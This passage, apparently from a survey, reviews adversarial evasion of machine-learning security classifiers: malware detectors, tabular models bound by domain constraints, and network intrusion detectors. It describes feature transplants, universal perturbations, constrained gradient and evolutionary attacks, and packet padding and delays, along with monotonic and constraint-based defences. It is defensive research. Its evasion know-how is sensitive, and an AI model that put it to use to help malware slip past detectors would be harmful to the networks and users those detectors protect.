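Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight, so the detector has to rely on many features and changing a few has little effect. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 2.5 and the ordinary detector gives several benign features a weight of −1. Adding three of them lowers the score to −0.5. If the hardened detector allows no weight below −0.25, the attacker needs to add 11 features to bring the score below zero, to −0.25. Under an L0 budget, which limits the number of features changed, the hardened detector would look almost four times as robust.

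Now suppose that a screen transplanted from a benign app brings 12 of these features with it. One transplant is then enough to evade the hardened detector, and it takes no more work than transplanting code with three features. The side effects help the attacker, who wants many benign features and doesn't mind which.

Pierazzi and colleagues similarly found that the real apps needed more feature changes to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the ordinary detector. But the two sets of altered apps differed little in their general statistics, and most stayed within the range of benign apps. They conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by the size of the perturbation overestimated the protection Sec-SVM gave.

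The four attacks leave the attacker with different freedoms.

| Change | Features within reach | Direction | Independence | What a defender could discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest entries, Grosse and colleagues | Those from the manifest | Up | Nearly full | Unused permissions, components without code |
| PDF mutation, Xu and colleagues | Those that depend on the object tree | Up and down | Little | Features such as font counts |
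| Unused content, Demetrio and colleagues | Those that extra content affects | Size up, proportions up or down | Very little | Data after the last section |
| Transplanted code, Pierazzi and colleagues | Those found in donor apps | Up | Little | Dead code, if the defender can identify it |

The attacks with little independence did at least as well as the one with nearly full independence, although the comparison is rough because they faced different detectors. A large supply of additions and some way to measure their effects can be enough for an attack to succeed, at least against static detectors, which examine a file without running it.

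### One change for many files

Attackers may not need a different change for each file. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) studied universal perturbations, where the same change causes errors on many inputs.

The first experiments changed feature vectors, using one dataset of Android apps and one of Windows programs. The attacker could add up to 20 features and remove none. With 20 additions, both linear detectors and neural networks misclassified more than 95% of the malware, whether the attack chose features separately for each program or used one list for all. The two approaches worked almost equally well against a linear detector because the best additions are the features with the most negative weights. Malware rarely has any of these already, so the list is nearly the same for every program.

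Labaca-Castro and colleagues then searched for short sequences of edits that would work on many real programs without breaking them. They report highly evasive variants for Android and Windows. Training the detector on such variants limited one Android attack to a success rate of about 20%, but also reduced detection of ordinary malware by about 3%.

The PDF experiment also produced reusable changes. One sequence of 61 edits got 334 of the 500 files past Hidost, and inserting a single page object got 155 files past PDFrate. A malware seller could spend days finding one such change and then apply it to every file with little extra work. This requires far less than the ability to set any feature to any value.

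### Classifiers whose score can only rise

If attackers can add content easily but remove little, a defender can design a detector so that adding content never helps an attacker evade it. In a monotonic classifier, increasing a feature never lowers the malware score.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that this protects a detector under one further condition, which is that no change available to the attacker lowers any feature. In the notation used so far, φ(T(z)) is then at least as large as φ(z) in every entry, so

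g(φ(T(z))) ≥ g(φ(z)).

Malware that scored above the threshold stays above it no matter how much the attacker adds, so the guarantee doesn't require a perturbation budget. It also holds whether or not the attacker can change features independently.

The condition on the features is easy to violate. Suppose a file of 1,000 bytes contains 300 zeros, so the proportion of zeros is 30%. Adding 1,000 nonzero bytes lowers the proportion to 15% without removing anything. A monotonic classifier that uses byte proportions is still open to this attack, but one that uses the number of zeros doesn't have this weakness.

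The protection also has a drawback, because benign features can no longer lower a program's score. In the toy app detector from earlier, the permission to send text messages has a weight of 3, and an advertising URL, a common library and a help screen have negative weights. A legitimate messaging app with all four items scores 3 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5. A monotonic version has to replace the negative weights with zero or more, which raises the app's score to at least 2.5, the malware's score, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the messaging app.

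Gimenez and colleagues measured the effect on Windows programs with two sets of features. They chose the first set, 40 features such as the number of sections, because attackers would find them hard to reduce. The second was EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes byte proportions. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware files. The table gives results for gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

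| Features | Classifier | AUC | Malware that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the chosen features, the ordinary classifier already resisted attack 99% of the time, so most of the improvement in robustness came from the choice of features. Making the classifier monotonic raised resistance to 100% but greatly reduced its ability to tell malware from benign files. With EMBER, monotonicity reduced accuracy without improving robustness, as one would expect when an attacker can lower some of the features by adding content.

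A newer design may avoid much of this loss in detection. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotonic detector by Incer and colleagues whose detection rate fell by about 13%. The paper's own detector, MalSets, converts the name of each item in an Android app into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest value in each position across all the lists, and combines these values using weights that can't be negative.

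Suppose a malicious item contributes 3 in some position and each benign item contributes −1. If the detector added the values, four benign items would lower the total to −1. If it took the largest value instead, the result would stay at 3 no matter how many benign items the attacker added. MalSets can also use items that never appeared in its training data, which made up 85% of the distinct items in the test period.

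Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on 30 months of later apps. None of five kinds of attack evaded it, even when they could add up to 100 pieces of benign code. That follows from the design as long as attackers only add content, so the more informative result is that MalSets also achieved state-of-the-art detection when there was no attack. But if a piece of malware differs from benign apps only in what it lacks, no monotonic detector can flag it without flagging those apps too.

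Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also evade a monotonic detector by inserting a small amount of malicious code into a benign app. They had added benign code to malware instead only because no dataset marked which lines of each malicious app were harmful. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier attack on PDF detectors that similarly inserted simple malicious content into harmless documents.

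This approach is consistent with the guarantee. When features only record which items are present, the combined app scores at least as high as the malicious code would alone, so the attack can work only if that code would pass by itself. Suppose a monotonic detector has weights of 1 for the text-message permission, 2 for a web address known from malware and 1 for reflection, with b = −2.5. Malware with the permission and the address scores 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. If the attacker can do without the address and moves only the message-sending code into a benign app that uses reflection, the result scores 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and passes. The attacker has in effect removed a feature, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

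### Rewriting instead of adding

Replacing code also falls outside the guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. The program still works, but the count of calls to the first function falls and the count for the second rises. A detector could use the sum of the two counts, which stays the same, but this requires knowing that the functions are interchangeable.

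Their system ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them into a monotonic classifier. On EMBER features, it had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted all the attacks on 96.0% of the malware, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. The full guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features, so a new kind of rewriting could defeat the system.

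Automated tools such as DroidBreaker can already hide features as well as add them. Herzog and colleagues also describe removal and obfuscation (making code harder to analyse) as feasible, although they exclude both from their tests. But Pierazzi and colleagues point out that antivirus companies often treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

Language models that write code could extend this further by proposing replacements that aren't on any existing list. Attackers could then lower more features as well as raise them, so monotonic detectors would protect against a smaller share of the available changes. Attackers still couldn't control each feature independently, because rewriting a function usually changes many features at once. They would also have to test each new version, since no software, including a language model, can decide program equivalence in general. Neither Gimenez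 and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues tested their detectors on malware that a language model had rewritten.

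## Dependencies between features in tabular data

Banks, hospitals and network operators keep much of their data in tables, where each row is a record and each column is a feature, which may be a sum of money, a count, a yes-or-no answer or a category. Researchers who attack classifiers for such data often have only the table, with no file to edit and run, so they can't check a changed object the way Xu and colleagues checked PDFs in a sandbox. Instead they write down rules that every real record obeys, called domain constraints, and check the changed feature vector against them.

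### The rules for a loan application

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint: features that the attacker can't change, limits on values, data types, and relations between features. The table splits data types into whole numbers and categories. Suppose a lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months, and someone applies to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month.

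| Kind of rule | Example | A value that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The lender sets the interest rate | The rate falls to 0.8% |
| Range | The amount is between $1,000 and $40,000 | −$500 |
| Whole number | Number of open credit accounts | 3.4 |
| One of several categories | Renter, owner or mortgage holder | 0.6 renter and 0.4 owner |
| Relation | Amount, rate and term determine the monthly payment | A payment that doesn't match |

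For an amount a, a monthly rate r and a term of k months, the monthly payment is

m = a · r(1 + r)ᵏ / ((1 + r)ᵏ − 1).

This applicant would pay $332.14 a month. Suppose an attack lowers the payment to $250 and changes nothing else. The new value is well within the normal range for loans, but 36 payments of $250 add up to $9,000, which is less than the applicant borrowed, so no loan that charges interest can have this record.

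The applicant could get a payment of $250 by asking for about $7,527 instead, or a payment of $222.44 by choosing a 60-month term. Both options change two features at once because the applicant chooses the amount and the term, and these determine the payment when the rate is fixed.

The first four kinds of rule only limit the values each feature can take, provided that home ownership counts as one feature with three values. The attacker can still combine the allowed values freely, so the reachable set R(x) is still a product X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ. A relation rules out some combinations of individually allowed values, so the attacker can no longer choose each feature's value independently.

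### Three ways to keep an attack within the rules

Most attacks on tabular data could not handle relations between features. Simonetto and colleagues list eight such attacks, some of which could handle integer and categorical features. Attacks that do handle relations use projection, penalties or evolutionary search, sometimes in combination.

Projection moves an invalid vector back to a valid one, ideally after every step. This is simple for rules about single features, where the program cuts a value off at its limit, rounds it, or sets the category with the highest value to 1 and the others to 0. If a relation gives one feature as a formula of others, the program can recompute it. For example, if a gradient step changes the term to 60 months and the payment to $340, the program keeps the new term and resets the payment to $222.44. This makes the record valid, but it may undo the change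 that was fooling the classifier.

A penalty measures how far a vector is from obeying a rule, so that the gradient can steer towards valid records. For a rule of the form A = B the penalty is |A − B|, and for A ≤ B it is the larger of 0 and A − B. The record with the $250 payment has a penalty of 82.14 before any scaling. If a record must satisfy two rules the penalties add up, and if either rule is enough the smaller penalty counts. With the score g and the constraints Ω as before, the attacker solves

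minimise g(x + δ) + Σ penalty(x + δ, ω), summed over all rules ω in Ω.

The two parts can conflict. If a higher payment would lower the score, the search may stop at a payment that is neither correct nor high enough to change the label.

Evolutionary search works like the genetic algorithms that attackers use on programs, but its candidates are records. It compares them on the classifier's output, the distance from the original record and the total penalty for breaking rules, and lower is better for all three. Suppose candidate A has values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. A beats candidate B, with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, but not candidate C, with 0.4, 0.1 and 0, because C has a lower penalty. The search keeps both A and C because either might lead to a successful attack.

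### A common framework for constrained attacks

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) presents a penalty attack and an evolutionary attack that accept the same list of rules for feature values. The user writes the rules as equations, inequalities and lists of allowed values, joined by "and" or "or", and the software turns each rule into a penalty.

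The gradient attack C-PGD builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. C-PGD adds penalties for breaking rules to the objective, except those whose shape makes them hard to optimise. A repair function handles the rules for those penalties after each step.

The evolutionary attack, MoEvA2, starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates by swapping blocks of feature values, randomly alters features that the attacker can change, and uses the three quantities above to choose which candidates to keep. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

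The researchers tested both attacks on neural networks for two tasks. The first used loan data from the company Lending Club, and the goal was to change the model's prediction from default to repayment. After processing, these data had 47 features and ten relations between them, including the payment formula. The attacker couldn't change 19 of the features because the company controlled them. The second task used CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic with 756 features, 324 of them fixed, and 360 relations. The goal was to make traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) look legitimate. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack found a vector that obeyed the rules, one that fooled the model, and one that did both.

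| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnet | PGD, then a solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, MoEvA2 succeeded on every record while following the rules that make a record valid. Ordinary PGD also fooled the model every time, but it never produced a valid record. When a mathematical solver found a valid record near each of PGD's results, the model classified all of them correctly. Testing with only these last two attacks could therefore suggest that the rules protect the model completely.

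C-PGD failed on the botnet data because each of the 360 rules added a term to its objective, and the gradients of these terms often conflicted. MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of the records after 100 generations of search and on all of them after 1,000. It did less well against random forests, which combine many decision trees, with success rates from 5.41% to 41.51% on four datasets.

The features ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker's budget allowed a loan record to move by an L2 distance of at most 0.2. Changing a yes-or-no answer moves the record by 1, so no attack could change even one such answer or switch a category, though a real applicant might find such changes easy.

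Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding relations as a defence. They gave the model new features, each computed from a pair of existing ones, and required the attacker to keep them consistent. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on the botnet data. But the new rules don't limit what an attacker can do. A lender's system, for example, would compute the extra features from whatever the applicant submitted, so they would always be consistent. The defence may still make the search harder or change the model in a useful way.

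### A stronger gradient attack and a benchmark

C-PGD's weak results came partly from its design. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) note that it shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the search was making progress, and always started from the original record. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves its step only when progress stalls, carries over some momentum from earlier steps, starts from a random nearby point as well as the original record, and recomputes dependent features after every step. On the loan data, C-PGD didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five types of neural network tested, while CAPGD lowered it from 68.3% to 0.2% for one network and from 66.4% to 55.5% for the most resistant.

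CAPGD still had no success on the botnet data, so the researchers combined it with evolutionary search in an attack called CAA. CAA runs CAPGD first, then uses evolutionary search on the records where CAPGD fails. CAA was up to five times faster than evolutionary search alone.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 models on five datasets. The table shows results for five types of neural network with ordinary training. Accuracy is measured on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

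| Data | Features | Relations | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0–95.3% |
| Loans | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0–53.6% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93–99% | 93–97% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

A large number of relations doesn't guarantee protection. The botnet data have by far the most, but one network lost all its accuracy on them and two others lost none. The length of the search also matters. In the researchers' tests of CAA, the accuracy of two more networks on the botnet data fell to zero when the evolutionary part ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100.

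The malware networks looked almost immune, which seems inconsistent with the successful attacks on real programs described earlier. The detectors were different, but the attack budget, an L2 distance of 0.5, may also explain part of the gap. If the features run from 0 to 1, adding a single imported function already exceeds that budget.

Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring constraints leads researchers to overestimate robustness, even though an unconstrained attacker has more freedom. This is at least partly because of the scoring. A vector that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack, and the model is scored as having labelled it correctly, so PGD's 0% success rate on the loan data would make the model look perfectly safe. If invalid vectors counted as successes instead, the same attack would make the botnet model look defenceless. In the benchmark, resistance to unconstrained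 attacks didn't predict resistance to constrained ones for models with ordinary training.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer types of model are also vulnerable. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These models learn from large numbers of synthetic tables, then classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at prediction time. Under CAA, accuracy on the loan data was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. The attacker had full access to the models and the labelled examples.

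Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, improved the penalty method by giving each rule its own adjustable weight. If vⱼ is the amount by which a vector breaks rule j, a simplified form of their objective for one record is

½‖δ‖₂² + Σ λⱼvⱼ + ½ Σ ρⱼvⱼ²,

and the need to fool the classifier enters as one more rule. The search lowers this quantity by changing δ and raises it by changing the weights λⱼ, so a rule that stays broken gets more and more weight. The main version looks for one universal perturbation that works on many records. Its success rate was between 2.90 and 47.90 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, depending on the data, and it ran at least 45 times faster.

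The payment formula limits what a universal perturbation can do. Borrowing an extra $1,000 at 1% a month adds $33.21 to the monthly payment over 36 months but $22.24 over 60 months. A single set of changes therefore cannot raise the amount and keep the payment correct for both loans, although it can leave the amount unchanged and alter other features.

Some tools still check only the simpler rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, which rounds whole-number features, repairs categories and gives less weight to attacks that move a record beyond an allowed distance. A change of twice that distance, for example, counts a tenth as much as one within the limit. But the validity checks the paper lists concern categories and don't compare one numerical feature with another, so the impossible loan with a $250 payment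 would pass.

### Why two similar studies reached opposite conclusions

Two studies led by Ryan Sheatsley reached different conclusions about whether domain constraints protect classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that obeyed the constraints and still fooled models for network data more than 95% of the time. It concludes that constraints don't appear to make a domain robust. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from PGD were invalid and that enforcing the constraints raised accuracy by up to 34%. It concludes that constrained domains are naturally more robust.

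Both studies used NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections labelled as harmless or as one of four kinds of attack, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Sheatsley and colleagues, 2020 | Sheatsley and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NSL-KDD with 41 features, and a second network dataset with 48 | NSL-KDD cut to 11 features, and phishing websites cut to 10 |
| Rules | Which features can occur with each network protocol | 5,330 learned rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for phishing, plus the range of values seen in each class |
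| Attack behind the main result | Changes a few features and applies the rules at each step | Shifts features together and repairs the result afterwards |
| Attacker's goal | The label "benign" | Any wrong label |

The 2020 attack adapts the saliency-map method. It picks the most useful feature, changes it and then checks the rules. For example, if it switches a connection's service to file transfer, which requires TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets any feature that can't occur with TCP to zero. In one run it attacked 3,884 connections and changed about four features per connection on average. The rules still left many features the attack could change, since 112 of the model's inputs were compatible with TCP.

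PGD changes many features at once, and each change can break a rule. In the 2021 study, a solver tried to repair the invalid records but could change at most 20% of the features, or about two out of ten or eleven. It failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples. The researchers counted every failure as a correct classification, so some of the gain in accuracy reflects the solver's limits. Other records became valid but no longer fooled the model, as happened with the solver in the botnet experiment.

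The most useful evidence for reconciling the studies is the 2021 paper's test of a new attack, CSP, which changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. So the choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. The figures of 82% and 34% show how badly a general-purpose attack does when the rules are enforced afterwards, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who plans around the rules from the start.

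The rules probably also made some difference. In early experiments, when the researchers enforced the learned rules at every step, valid changes were sometimes confined to small, separate regions around a record. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the 2020 attack under the 2021 rules on the same features.

The 2020 study also tested attackers who control only some of the 41 features. As attackers controlled fewer features, their success rate began to fall noticeably at about 12. With five randomly chosen features, the attack succeeded slightly less than half the time. This shows that an attacker can do damage without controlling most features. But real attackers don't control a random selection, and the features they can change could be more or less useful than average.

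### Rules learned from data

Experts can't always list every rule, so some researchers use software to infer them from the data. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that at least one real record breaks. The remaining rules become the constraints.

Such a set of rules can be unsound, meaning it accepts some invalid records, or incomplete, meaning it rejects some valid ones. In the paper's example, the remote-login service SSH requires the protocol TCP, the clock service NTP requires another protocol, UDP, and the address service DNS can use either. If the data contain no DNS connections over UDP, no record violates the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP", so the rule is kept. The set is then incomplete because it rejects DNS over UDP,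 which is valid.

The opposite error, accepting an invalid combination, can occur even with good data. In their experiments, the researchers let each rule name only one value per feature, because this gives the most permissive constraints and therefore the strongest attacker. In the example, every rule of this form fails on at least one of the four valid combinations. For instance, "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS" fails on NTP over UDP. No rules remain, so the software accepts SSH over UDP.

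When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone, those rules rejected 1.7% of the genuine test records for NSL-KDD and 0.45% for phishing. These rates are low compared with 82%, but on a network with a million connections a day, a 1.7% rate would cause 17,000 false alarms a day. An attacker also has a reason to look for valid records that are rare in the training data.

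Some learned rules describe the habits of past attackers. Under one such rule, connections to a service that had certain errors were spread over many destinations. In the data, this pattern came almost entirely from scans for computers to attack. Someone who scanned differently would violate the rule, but their traffic would still be possible on a real network.

Better mining methods can reduce these errors. *CaFA* (2025) uses database software to find combinations of values that never occur, runs a gradient attack designed for tables, and projects the result onto the mined constraints. These constraints were more sound and more complete than those in earlier work. But Djilani and colleagues couldn't use CaFA on their data because the mining software can't handle too many constraints. The time that Sheatsley and colleagues' method needs also grows exponentially with the number of features,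 so they cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

Hand-written rules can also be too strict. For the loans, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's limits to its smallest and largest values in the training data, so an application for one dollar more than the largest past loan would count as invalid.

The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues lets a defender rule out real attacks only if every valid object satisfies the constraints. If the constraints reject some valid records, a model could pass a test that uses them and still be open to an attack using one of those records.

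### Valid records that an attacker can't produce

Even a perfect set of rules would only describe which records can exist, not whether a particular attacker could turn one record into another. A loan application with an income of $90,000 may be consistent in every column and resemble thousands of real ones, but someone who earns $40,000 would still have to forge payslips to submit it.

The 2021 framework assumes that the attacker can directly modify a chosen subset of the features, and its rules limit only which combinations the system accepts. This is realistic for the amount and term of a loan, but much less so for the intensive-care data in TabularBench, where the features describe a patient's condition. Nobody can set a patient's blood values to chosen numbers, even if those numbers satisfy all 31 relations. Testing a model on such inputs may still show how fragile it is when its inputs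 contain errors.

An attacker may also not know all the features. *TabularBench* (Simonetto et al.) notes that lenders often compute extra features and keep them secret. Suppose a lender divides the monthly payment by the applicant's income. An applicant who asks for a longer loan changes this ratio without knowing that the model uses it. The record remains consistent because the lender's system calculates the ratio, but the score may differ from what the attacker predicted.

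The changed record also has to serve the attacker's purpose. In the 2020 network experiments, the adversarial attack often changed the service to IRC, a chat system, because most IRC connections in the data were harmless. The changed record obeyed the protocol rules, but someone trying to overload a web server can't do it by sending chat traffic. The 2021 study tried to preserve the purpose by keeping each feature within the range seen for that kind of network attack. This works only roughly, because each value can be typical of the attack while the combination isn't.

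Researchers could settle the question for a loan model by filling in a new application, submitting it to a copy of the lender's system, and comparing the features the system computes with the attack's feature vector. None of the loan experiments described here did this.

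## Partial control over network traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when some of it resembles an attack. Many of these systems classify records like the rows of a table, but each record summarises packets, the small units in which computers send data. Researchers can therefore change the packets, rerun the summarising software and look at the resulting record, which is the kind of test that the loan experiments lacked.

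### From packets to flow records

The first intrusion detectors inspected the contents of packets. This takes a lot of computing power and doesn't work on encrypted traffic, as Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021). Many newer detectors use flow records instead. A program called a feature extractor groups the packets that two endpoints exchange in one session and computes statistics such as the session's duration, the number of bytes in each direction and the average gap between packets. A typical record has several dozen of these features.

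The extractor runs on the defender's equipment, so an attacker can't overwrite a number in a record without compromising the extractor, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out. Someone who had already taken over part of the detection system would have simpler ways to reach their goal than a subtle evasion attack. An attack on features can lengthen the recorded duration just by raising the number, but a real attacker has to reprogram the malware to wait between messages, which affects other features too.

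### Three degrees of control

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, divides flow features into three groups according to who determines their values.

| Degree of control | What determines the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The attacker's own packets | Destination port, number and size of packets sent |
| Indirectly controllable | The attacker's behaviour over time, often mixed with other traffic | Average rate of a flow, number of recent connections to one server |
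| Uncontrollable | The server or the network | Bytes in the server's reply, the server's response time |

A second paper, Li's *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), describes indirectly controllable features as totals that an attacker can influence by repeating the same behaviour across many flows. A single connection hardly changes such a total.

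Attackers can often directly control only a minority of the features. Li classes 14 of 25 features as directly controllable in the dataset CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. Attackers can directly control some timing features but not others. They decide when to send each packet and so control the gaps between their own packets, but the average gap over the whole flow also depends on when the server replies.

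Researchers disagree about whether attackers can control some features. Li counts TCP flags, the markers that open, close or reset a connection, as directly controllable, along with the sender's initial window size. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) leaves both unchanged because an attacker doesn't choose how the protocol software frames an exchange. But Zaro lets the attacker change the overall rate of a flow, which Li classes as indirectly controllable. Both views of the flags are defensible, since an attacker with special software can write any flag into a packet, but a connection with the wrong flags may never open.

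"Uncontrollable" is also a little too strong, because someone who requests a longer web page will usually get a longer reply, even though they can't choose its exact size. And if malware reports to a server that the attacker runs, the attacker controls both ends of the connection.

### Delaying and padding a small flow

Suppose an attacker sends four packets of 60, 100, 100 and 140 bytes, at 0, 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The server sends one reply of 600 bytes at 3 seconds. The attacker can change this flow by sending the last packet at 8 seconds instead of 4, or by padding two of the packets with 100 extra bytes each. The values in the table are for a server that ignores the padding.

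| Feature | Original | Delay | Padding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes from the attacker | 400 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Bytes from the server | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Duration (seconds) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 200 | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| Mean gap between packets (seconds) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bytes per second | 250 | 125 | 300 | 150 |

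The delay changes the duration, the mean gap and the rate together. Padding changes the bytes sent, the total, the mean size and the rate. An attack that edits the record directly could set the rate to 125 bytes per second and leave the other features unchanged, but no real flow could produce that record, because 1,000 bytes in 4 seconds is 250 bytes per second.

The attacker can still hold one feature steady by combining edits. To raise the mean packet size to 240 and keep the rate at 250, they would pad the packets and stretch the flow to 1,200 / 250 = 4.8 seconds. They can reach many combinations, but all of them satisfy the same formulas. Apruzzese and colleagues mention two further limits. A TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes, and some flow collectors cap the duration of a flow, so a very long delay would presumably split one session into two records.

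The changed traffic also has to do what the attacker wants. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for different kinds of network attack. Flooding a server to overwhelm it requires a high traffic rate, as does guessing passwords. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server with many unfinished requests, requires a low rate and particular flags. An SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a web form, mainly requires its content to arrive intact. Halving the rate therefore has almost no effect on an SQL injection, but it halves the number of passwords an attacker can guess per second. Padding hinders the slow attack because it raises the rate.

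### Attacks that build traffic packet by packet

Apruzzese and colleagues rate how realistic an attack is by how much power it assumes the attacker has over the training data, the features, the model, and feedback from the detector, and by whether the attacker changes traffic or features. Their survey covers work up to March 2021, and its table has 23 entries for papers from 2010 to 2019. The attacker changed features in 20 of these entries and traffic in only three.

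They conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, has no access to the training data and gets no feedback. Feedback is scarce because alerts go to an administrator and every test message is itself suspicious traffic. An attacker might still learn something if the system automatically blocks the traffic it detects, or if they can buy the same commercial product and experiment on it.

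You and colleagues attack at the packet level using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program goes through a malicious flow one packet at a time and chooses how much to lengthen the header, how much to pad the content, how long to wait before sending, and which flags to add. It never shortens a packet or removes a flag, so the original content stays intact.

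After each packet, the program recomputes the flow's features and passes them to the detector. The reward rises when the detector's output moves towards "benign" and falls when the flow's rate moves away from the original or the program adds more padding. The program always computes the features from a list of packets, so the totals, means and rates agree without repair.

You et al. tested five kinds of attack traffic from three datasets against six types of detector. On average, 92.78% of the flows that a detector had originally caught got past it after they were altered. The lowest rate was 87.4%, for slow denial of service against a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the highest was 96.9%. The slow attack was the hardest to disguise because the program could only lengthen packets, which raised the traffic rate, and a slow attack has to keep that rate low.

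These rates are strong evidence that dependencies between flow features don't protect a detector. They are weaker evidence on whether the attacks would still work. You et al. judge this from statistics such as the traffic rate, which for slow attacks that evaded detection differed from the original by an average of 33% to 63%, depending on the detector. Someone would have to send such traffic to a server to find out whether it still ties the server up.

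The attacker in these experiments also gets a lot of information. You et al. assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector's features, but the attacker's program receives the current flow features as input and the detector's response after every packet. Training took about 4,000 rounds. By the standards of Apruzzese et al., few attackers could get that much feedback from a live system. An attacker could train against a substitute model instead, and You et al. cite earlier work that builds one with few queries.

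### How studies from 2026 change flow records

Most of the other 2026 studies considered here still change flow records. They differ in how much freedom the attacker has and in how that freedom is described.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, let the attack change every feature, constraining each only to its observed range. They call the result "model-space vulnerability" and say it doesn't establish that the traffic could exist. They also compare the attack with random noise of the same size. Against TabICL on the dataset CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat noise by 35.1 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget but by only 0.6 points at the largest. At the largest budget, almost any disturbance changed the model's answer, so the high success rate is little evidence that the attack itself was effective.

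Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, also place no validity rules on the attack and acknowledge that some of the changed records could not come from a real flow. Their results depend heavily on the attack method. On HIKARI-2021, the average accuracy of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 99.7% under the attack ZOO and 43.8% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. These averages cover budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. ZOO's gradient estimates are mostly zero here because a decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold.

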